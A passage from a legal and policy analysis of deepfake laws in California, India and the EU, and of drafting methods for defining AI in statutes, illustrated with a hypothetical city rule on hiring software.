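California argued that the law's definition excluded parody because parody is not presented as authentic. But the state had said earlier in the case that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. When the judge later asked whether the law covered the video, the state's lawyer took no position.

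In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that California's AB 2839 was unconstitutional. The law singled out speech by topic and viewpoint, since it banned fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. California therefore had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

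Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. In 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice had urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he found that the state had less restrictive options. It could have covered only false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who were actually harmed to sue. AB 2839 instead let anyone who saw the video sue. He added that a mandatory label "would kill the joke". He also found the wording too vague, because a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might help her with some voters and hurt her with others.

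The overbreadth doctrine was secondary in the ruling. Mendez wrote that a law that discriminates between ideas is invalid "regardless of overbreadth", then added that AB 2839's unconstitutional applications would regularly outweigh its constitutional ones. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how much parody a law without viewpoint discrimination could cover.

It is also less convincing on whether the alternatives would work. A ban limited to false voting information would miss a fake video of a candidate accepting a bribe, one of the legislature's own examples. The candidate could sue for defamation, but the case would probably not be decided before the election. California's expert testified that such fakes spread too quickly for the government to counter. Mendez gave more weight to evidence that crowdsourced fact-checking on social media was already working.

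The order protects only three plaintiffs: Kohls, Kelly Chang Rickert and the satirical website The Babylon Bee. California could still enforce AB 2839 against everyone else.

### California tries again

Legislators rewrote AB 2839 in response to the lawsuit, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025). Newsom signed the new version on September 19, 2026, and it took effect immediately so it would apply to the November election. The ban now starts 30 days before an election instead of 120, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026). Ordinary viewers can no longer sue, but the person depicted, candidates, campaign committees and election officials can.

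The new law exempts unlabeled satire if "a reasonable person would understand" that it is satire. The definition already covers only media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, so the exemption matters when the voice is convincing but the words are absurd, as in the Harris video. Deadpan satire that fools reasonable people still needs a label, so the objection to forced labels remains, though the label can be smaller. On a video 1,080 pixels high and 1,920 wide, the minimum is 4 percent of 1,080, or about 43 pixels.

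AB 502 is broader in one respect than the law it replaced. It covers fakes that would be "material to a voter's electoral decisions", whether they harm or help the candidate. A fabricated video of a candidate rescuing a drowning child was probably legal before and may now be illegal. The change addresses the complaint about viewpoint discrimination by restricting more speech.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition opposed an earlier draft. In August 2026 the Babylon Bee challenged a similar labeling requirement in New Mexico, arguing that a label "spoils the joke", according to The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire*.

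### The law for platforms

The second law Newsom signed in 2024, AB 2655, required large online platforms to block deceptive election content. Its definition of that content, as described in MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, was much like AB 2839's. It covered portrayals that show candidates saying things they did not say and that are likely to harm their reputations or chances of winning.

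The same definition can lead to more satire being taken down when a platform has to apply it. Kohls knows that his video is a joke, but a platform has to judge it among millions of uploads and loses little by blocking a doubtful one. The video site Rumble and other opponents of the law argue that it would lead platforms to censor too much.

Mendez struck down AB 2655 without deciding that question. He held in the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that the law conflicts with Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that generally stops courts from treating websites as the publishers of their users' posts. The order protects Rumble and X Corp., which runs the social network X.

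California appealed in September 2025. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X Corp., relies on Section 230 and says eleven outside briefs support its side. The opponents also raise the overbreadth doctrine, which could matter if the appeals court disagrees with Mendez about Section 230. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

### India's draft and final rules

India's draft labeling rule covered ordinary editing, though India later fixed most of the problem. In October 2025, its information technology ministry proposed labels for "synthetically generated information", which the draft defined to include any audiovisual content that AI had modified or generated, according to LexisNexis. Read literally, this covers a holiday photo if the phone used AI to correct the colors. If most photos carried a label, people could no longer use it to spot deepfakes.

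The ministry issued final rules on February 10, 2026, and they took effect ten days later. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* reports that the ministry narrowed the definition after feedback. The definition now covers audio and visual content created or altered by computer so that it appears real and seems indistinguishable from a natural person or a real event.

That change has less effect than it seems to, because an ordinary portrait also appears real and shows a natural person. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Client Alert Summary on SGI Amendments* (2026) describes the definition as covering content that looks real "despite the falsehood", which would exclude honest photos. But Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* paraphrases the definition more fully and includes no such condition.

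The exclusions therefore largely determine what the rules cover. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* lists three: routine or good-faith editing, such as color adjustment and compression; educational and similar materials; and accessibility improvements. According to lawweb.in (2026), routine editing qualifies only if it does not materially misrepresent the meaning. This condition is useful because even a color adjustment can mislead, for example if a newspaper darkens a suspect's face to make him look more threatening.

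A harder case is a phone that takes several group photos and combines everyone's best expression. Each smile is real, but the people never all smiled at once. Whether this misrepresents the meaning probably depends on whether the picture shows a birthday party or a meeting between rival politicians.

None of the exclusions in India's definition of synthetic content mentions satire, so a realistic voice clone of a politician counts as synthetic even if the joke is obvious. Platforms with more than five million users must ask uploaders whether their content is AI-generated and use technical tools to check the answer. A fabricated quotation posted as plain text is outside the definition, although other rules on unlawful content still apply.

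### Labels under the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires labels but bans no content. It gives different duties to the company that provides an AI system and to anyone who uses it professionally.

The provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect where it came from. This duty does not apply if the system has "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially change the user's input. Automatic color correction easily qualifies for this exemption. The group photo is less certain, and the answer may change, because an unusual feature can become "standard" once every phone has it.

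The duty to mark text has caused the most complaints. In August 2026, after Anthropic explained how it watermarks Claude's text, Masnick (2026) argued in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector* that the threat had never really materialized and that the duty would mainly burden people who use AI properly. He also thought Anthropic had gone further than the Act seems to require. A company may go further because it is hard to tell a request to correct a letter, which the exception could cover, from a request to write one.

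The EU AI Act requires professional users to tell the public when they publish a deepfake, which it defines as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the content is part of an "evidently" satirical or artistic work, they can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A note in the caption or credits might be enough, which is much easier for a comedian than the label California required in 2024. Deadpan satire may not be evident enough to qualify for this lighter rule.

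People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not have to disclose anything. This exemption covers a teenager who makes a joke video for friends, but also a hobbyist whose fake clip of a politician reaches a million viewers.

### The ban on intimate-image generators

Labeling a fabricated nude picture does little for the person whose face appears in it. The Omnibus that amended the AI Act in July 2026 therefore also banned AI systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers a provider if the system's purpose is to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable safeguards.

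A hypothetical app removes the clothes from any photo a user uploads. Making these images is its purpose, so the provider cannot keep it on the market by adding a watermark. If the app does nothing to check who is in the picture, misuse is easy to foresee, and the second part of the ban would apply even if the provider claimed that the app was only for people who upload pictures of themselves.

A general image model may be able to produce the same picture, but its provider can keep offering it if its safeguards are reasonable. These might include refusing requests to undress a real person and checking images before users see them. A ban based only on purpose would have missed this model, while one based only on capability would have covered nearly every image generator. The wording avoids the FCC's mistake in reading "capacity" in the autodialer law.

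It also avoids the problem with Connecticut's "cannot discuss" condition for game characters. A provider with good filters does not violate the EU ban just because one determined user gets around them. But "reasonable" is a standard, so providers can't be certain what it requires. Fines for violating one of the Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so cautious companies may also block harmless requests, such as medical illustrations or swimwear ads.

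Downloadable models may be a gap in the ban. Users can remove the safeguards, and a developer that publishes only a model's parameters may argue that it has supplied a model and so falls outside the ban, which concerns AI systems.

### Three edits under five rules

The table assumes that the voice clone imitates a candidate shortly before an election and that the intimate image shows a private person.

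| Rule | Phone's color correction | Satirical voice clone | Fabricated intimate image | Does it also cover fakes made without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (2024) | Excluded as a minor change | Banned unless labeled, if it sounds authentic | Not covered | Yes, if digital |
| California AB 502 (2026) | Excluded as a minor change | Exempt if recognizable as satire or labeled | Not covered | Yes, if digital |
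| India's final rules | Excluded as routine editing | Covered if realistic | Covered | Yes, if made by computer |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Exempt as standard editing | Light disclosure if evidently satirical | Marking, and disclosure by professional users | No |
| EU ban | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on the tool's purpose and safeguards | No |

All five rules leave color correction alone, but they treat the voice clone very differently. The gaps in the last column matter because people made convincing fakes before generative AI. In 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, spread online after someone slowed it down to make her sound drunk. Slowing a video takes only ordinary software, so Article 50 would not require a label.

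The EU ban likewise misses intimate images made by hand in a photo editor, although the victim may suffer just as much. Extending it to every tool that can make such images could ban ordinary photo-editing software, and editing by hand takes time and skill that an app makes unnecessary. Punishing the person who publishes the image covers more of these cases. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce and publish such images without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm, whether or not the person used AI.

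California and India avoid the gap by referring to digital or computer-made content, but their wording can cover more comedy. If an impressionist uses a phone to record her convincing imitation of a candidate, the recording is arguably "digitally created", and under AB 2839 she might have needed the same label that Kohls did.

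## Which drafting methods narrow a rule without leaving gaps?

A deepfake law limited to AI misses fakes made with ordinary software, but one that covers all digital content can reach an impressionist's recording. Drafters have to choose between a *technology-specific* law, which names the tool it regulates, and a *technology-neutral* law, which describes conduct or effects and applies no matter which tool people use.

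### Naming the technology or leaving it out

The usual argument for neutral wording is that it lasts. Congress wrote the US Copyright Act of 1976 to protect works in any medium "now known or later developed", hoping it would need fewer updates (Linford, 2016, *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*). A specific term can go out of date within a few years. Weitzel gave the example of a law on abusive images that defines AI by generative adversarial networks, a common way to make images in 2018. Such a law would miss diffusion models, the most common method by 2024.

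Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, argued that neutral wording may treat existing technologies fairly but cannot guarantee the same for later ones, because inventions allow conduct that the rule's drafters did not have in mind. In vitro fertilization, for example, produced embryos outside the body, which older rules might cover or miss by accident. She concluded that lawmakers should aim for a legal system that keeps treating technologies fairly, and rely on agencies, courts and law reform bodies to do what drafting alone cannot.

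In 1994 the US Congress required telecommunications carriers to build systems that the police could wiretap. The hearings were mostly about digital telephone networks, but the law's wording was technology-neutral, and in 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband internet providers. Libraries and universities objected that they might have to build surveillance access into their own networks, a cost that Congress had hardly discussed.

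Another federal law, on tracing calls, used the narrower phrase "numbers dialed". It kept working when people moved from landlines to mobile phones but did not clearly cover internet traffic, so Congress debated the question and amended the law in 2001. A specific term can therefore make the legislature reconsider a rule when the facts change, but it leaves a gap until the legislature acts. How much the gap matters depends on what other law applies in the meantime. While the tracing law was unclear, the police still had to respect the constitutional limits on searches. If a hiring law doesn't cover the software that rejected an applicant, she can still sue for discrimination, but she may not know that the employer used any software.

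Brad Greenberg proposed a compromise for copyright in which Congress would list categories of technology, such as devices for recording audiovisual works, and the law would also cover anything substantively equivalent. An agency would decide which inventions qualified. The maker of an invention that did not qualify would usually pay a license fee instead of risking a court order to shut down. Greenberg argued that technology-neutral laws apply old rules to inventions whose drawbacks nobody has studied, and that they tend to favor established businesses. Judges also disagree about which technologies are alike. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, yet courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems had different designs.

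Linford agreed with much of the critique but doubted the remedy. Listing categories would replace one unclear boundary with many, and copyright owners might have to wait for the agency to tell them whether they had any right. An AI law that listed "résumé rankers", "interview analyzers" and anything equivalent would have both problems.

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubted that there is a right definition of robots or AI. They warned that California had defined "bot" so broadly that having a smartphone might make a person one. They also warned that federal vehicle safety standards, which assume a human driver, could exclude self-driving cars. Their main advice was to "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning behavior rather than things. If a law must distinguish robots from other entities, they would generally let courts do so case by case, or have regulators write a temporary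 definition if the law must have one.

This advice works well for driving, since a rule against driving dangerously applies whether or not the car counts as a robot. It helps less when the verb is as hard to define as the noun. New York's task force could not agree on what it meant to "assist" in a decision, and the verbs "obtain" and "retain" made San Francisco's iPhones illegal. Regulators don't always do better than legislators. The FCC reinterpreted the definition of an autodialer so that it covered every smartphone, and a court set that interpretation aside.

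A legislature can avoid a bad definition by passing no new law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argued that the general law on injuries, contracts, fraud and crime can already handle most of the problems that AI raises. Legislators who write special rules have to guess how a technology will develop, large companies help shape those rules, and agencies then avoid updating them because the process is slow and legally risky. Waller, a visiting fellow at the University of Bradford, would also drop "AI" as a legal term, but would still regulate in response to new harms in fields such as medical diagnosis or policing.

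General laws, such as those against fraud, avoid the problem of defining a technology because they apply whatever tool is used. But they mostly help people who know that someone has harmed them. A customer usually notices when goods she paid for never arrive, whereas a rejected job applicant sees only her own result, and the evidence of bias lies in hundreds of other people's results. A duty to test hiring software would produce that evidence, but the law imposing it would have to define which software it covers.

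### Three approaches to a definition

Schuett recommends that such a law define the source of the risk instead of AI. Definitions based on intelligence can miss dangerous systems. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians does not qualify, although it is more dangerous than one that can. A definition based on capability could cover a virtual assistant that can buy things for its user and exclude one that only reminds its user of friends' birthdays.

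Schuett also suggested combining conditions, as in a regulation for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Each added condition excludes harmless systems but also some harmful ones. If three conditions each fit 90 percent of the harmful systems and 30 percent of the harmless ones, independently of one another, a rule requiring all three would cover about 73 percent of the harmful systems and about 3 percent of the harmless ones.

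| The law covers systems that meet | Harmful systems covered | Harmless systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.9³ ≈ 73% | 0.3³ ≈ 3% |
| At least one condition | 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% | 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% |

A condition is worth adding to a rule only if it separates harmful systems from harmless ones. In a rule on face recognition, "for law enforcement purposes" does this well because it excludes unlocking a phone. Adding "based on supervised learning" would leave a gap, because a system trained without labels can also misidentify a suspect.

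Some lawyers would rather let courts define AI. Schuett replied that this only changes who has to define the term, but accepted that the preference depends partly on legal tradition. Lawyers in civil law countries tend to want definitions in the statute, while common law lawyers are more used to judges developing them.

A simple, broad definition can also be better, because a narrow one can encourage companies to use worse software. If a hiring law covers only trained models, an employer has a reason to keep an old points table that needs no audit, even if a trained model would choose more fairly. A definition that covers both removes this incentive and leaves less room for dispute about which software is covered. But drafters then have to narrow the law entirely through its trigger and duties. Colorado's 2024 act combined a broad definition with a loose trigger and heavy duties, and the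 legislature replaced it before anyone enforced it.

Weitzel doubted that one definition could serve every law and advised legislators to choose which way to err. He thought a law on autonomous weapons should cover too much, because the main danger is a developer who designs around the law. He thought a telemarketing law should cover too little, because a few extra sales calls do less damage than adding a few thousand dollars to every app developer's costs. The harm from missing a system is enormous compared with the burden on a harmless one for weapons, but not for telemarketing.

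Weitzel also compared vague and detailed wording. Vague wording suits a new field because officials can adapt it, but it deters cautious developers and may attract those who hope to exploit it. Detailed wording gives clearer guidance but takes more work. For example, the AI Act's high-risk category includes some marine equipment, which EU law defines by reference to international conventions, so a developer who wanted to know everything the category covers would have to read maritime law.

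The framework's weakness is that Weitzel calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers systems that are not powerful, even though a simple system can do serious harm. The credit officer's points table in the earlier loan example is among the least powerful kinds of software, but using it can still lead to unfair loan refusals. Legislators can also err toward covering too much for some requirements and too little for others within one law. They could require a short notice for a wide range of tools, since an unnecessary notice costs little, and limit a ban or an expensive audit to a narrower group.

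### How each method fails

Definitions are only one way to set a law's scope. The table compares seven other methods.

| Method | Strength | How it fails | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of exclusions | Quickly frees known harmless tools | Leaves out new harmless tools, or frees a risky use of a listed tool | Colorado's exclusion of fraud filters |
| Test of purpose | Developers can apply it before a sale | Companies can describe a risky tool as something else | Office assistants that can rank applicants |
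| Test of effect | Stays close to the harm | The answer may depend on use that the developer cannot see | Credit scores on which some lenders rely heavily |
| Size limit | Cheap to check | Misses small dangerous systems and goes out of date | Training compute |
| Rebuttable presumption | Corrects mistakes case by case | Favors companies that can afford to gather evidence | The AI Act's rule on systemic risk |
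| Official examples | Settle common cases | Leave the cases between them open and may conflict with the rule | The Commission's guidance on logistic regression |
| Power to update | Can correct both overbreadth and underbreadth | Works only if officials notice the fault and act | Computer export limits |

A law that covers everything except listed tools will cover a new harmless tool until someone adds it to the list, while a law that covers only listed uses, as the AI Act does with Annex III, leaves out a new dangerous use until someone adds it. Drafters can choose between the two types of list by deciding which error they would rather risk.

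Combining drafting methods can close gaps that each method would leave on its own. For example, the EU's ban on intimate-image generators combines a test of purpose with a test of foreseeable results and safeguards.

Presumptions work best when they put the burden of proof on whoever has the evidence, as Colorado's draft rule on rankings does. But a presumption of coverage can correct only overbreadth, because a system that never triggers it remains outside the rule.

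Examples are most useful in pairs that differ in one respect. The two promotion spreadsheets in California's 2024 proposal showed employers that coverage depended on how they used a program rather than on the program itself. An unexplained list of tools would have given them little help with a tool that wasn't on it.

### A hiring rule in four versions

Suppose a city wants to prevent hiring software from unfairly excluding people in ways that go unnoticed. Its proposed rule would require employers that use covered software to tell applicants and to check once a year whether the software puts any group at a disadvantage. The first draft covers "any automated tool used in hiring", and the city tests that definition on eight tools.

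| Tool | What it does | Risk that concerns the city |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduler | Books interviews at times that applicants choose | None |
| Spelling corrector | Uses a trained model to correct the employer's job ads | None |
| Score sheet | Adds up interviewers' marks | None beyond the marks themselves |
| Ad targeter | Learns from past clicks whom to show a job ad | Older people may never see the ad |
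| Résumé search | Uses a trained model to extract facts that recruiters can search | May miss a nurse's license |
| Summarizer | Uses a language model to describe each applicant in a paragraph | May leave out a degree |
| Ranker | Orders applicants by their likeness to past hires | May repeat past bias |
| Automatic rejecter | Refuses anyone with a career gap of over a year, under a rule that a manager wrote | Shuts out parents who took time off |

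The first draft covers all eight, including three that do not pose the risk.

The city's first revision limits the rule to "tools used in hiring whose output comes from a model trained on data". This excludes the scheduler and the score sheet, but still covers the spelling corrector. It also excludes the automatic rejecter, because a person wrote the rule that the rejecter applies.

The second revision defines the rule by human involvement instead of technique. It adapts a definition of automated decision-making that Schuett took from European data protection authorities, "the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement", to cover "software that decides, without human involvement, whether an applicant goes forward". The rule again covers the automatic rejecter and excludes the spelling corrector. But it also excludes the résumé search, the summarizer and the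 ranker, because a recruiter makes the final choice, and the ad targeter, because people who never see the ad never become applicants.

The third revision describes what the software does to applicants. It covers "software that scores, ranks, filters or summarizes applicants, if it removes any of them or if anyone choosing among them sees its output first". It excludes software that only adds up marks people gave after considering each applicant, unless the software also removes applicants by itself.

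| Version | Harmless tools released | Risky tools lost |
|---|---|---|
| First draft: any automated tool | None | None |
| First revision: trained on data | Scheduler, score sheet | Automatic rejecter |
| Second revision: no human involvement | Scheduler, spelling corrector, score sheet | Ad targeter, résumé search, summarizer, ranker |
| Third revision: effect on applicants | Scheduler, spelling corrector, score sheet | Ad targeter |

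Under the third revision, the rule applies if a recruiter saw the ranking before choosing, however much weight she gave it. The software's records may let an inspector check whether she saw it. This version is somewhat overbroad, because it also covers an employer whose recruiters look at the ranking and ignore it.

Without the exclusion, the rule would cover a score sheet, because it scores applicants. The exclusion is also hard to abuse. An employer that copied the ranker's weights into a spreadsheet would not qualify, because the numbers would not be marks that people gave after considering each applicant. The employer would also lose the exclusion if it set the score sheet to reject everyone below 20 points.

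The rule still does not cover the ad targeter. The city could extend the rule to "people who might apply", but an employer cannot easily notify people who never saw its ad. A separate rule on job advertising that required only the yearly check would fit better.

Until the city writes that rule, it has to decide whether to accept the gap. Suppose that among 1,000 employers, 900 use a scheduler, 900 a spelling corrector, 800 a score sheet and 100 an ad targeter. The first draft burdens 2,600 harmless uses that the third revision doesn't, but it also covers 100 risky uses that the third revision misses. If the duties prevent the harm, the first draft is better only when missing one ad targeter does more than 26 times as much damage as burdening one harmless use.

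The third revision also covers a ninth tool, the search box in a recruiter's email program. When she types "forklift" to find applicants with forklift experience, the program filters applicants and she sees the results before choosing. The search may miss someone who wrote "lift truck", but a yearly audit of an email program would be excessive. The city could exclude searches that only match the words a recruiter types. The résumé search would stay covered because a trained model decides which facts to extract.

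The third revision looked better on the first eight tools partly because the drafter had them in mind when writing it. Machine learning developers deal with the same problem by testing a model on examples kept out of its training. Drafters could ask someone else to choose a second set of tools, and test the text on them only once it is finished.

### Testing and review in practice

Checking drafts against real examples has improved some of them. The European Commission raised its compute criterion for general-purpose models after examining actual models, and appliedAI tested the draft AI Act on business systems and found where companies needed guidance. San Francisco reviewed its own equipment only after its face recognition ban had passed, and doing so a few months earlier could have prevented the mistake with the iPhones.

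These cases show that testing a draft on examples can expose faults, but none compares a tested draft with a similar untested one, so they don't show how much testing improves the average law. A test on products that companies volunteer could also find plenty of overbreadth and little underbreadth, because a company has a reason to report a harmless tool that the draft covers but not a risky one that it misses. Drafters would need to get examples of risky tools that the draft misses from complaints, lawsuits or researchers.

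Reviewing a law after it passes helps only if the reviewers know what it is for. US officials kept revising the export limits on computers without clearly saying which security interests the limits protected, and more frequent reviews would not have fixed that. The city could avoid this problem by publishing its list of tools with the hiring rule, and its reason for covering or excluding each one. A later reviewer could then see that the city had left out the ad targeter on purpose but had not thought of the email search.
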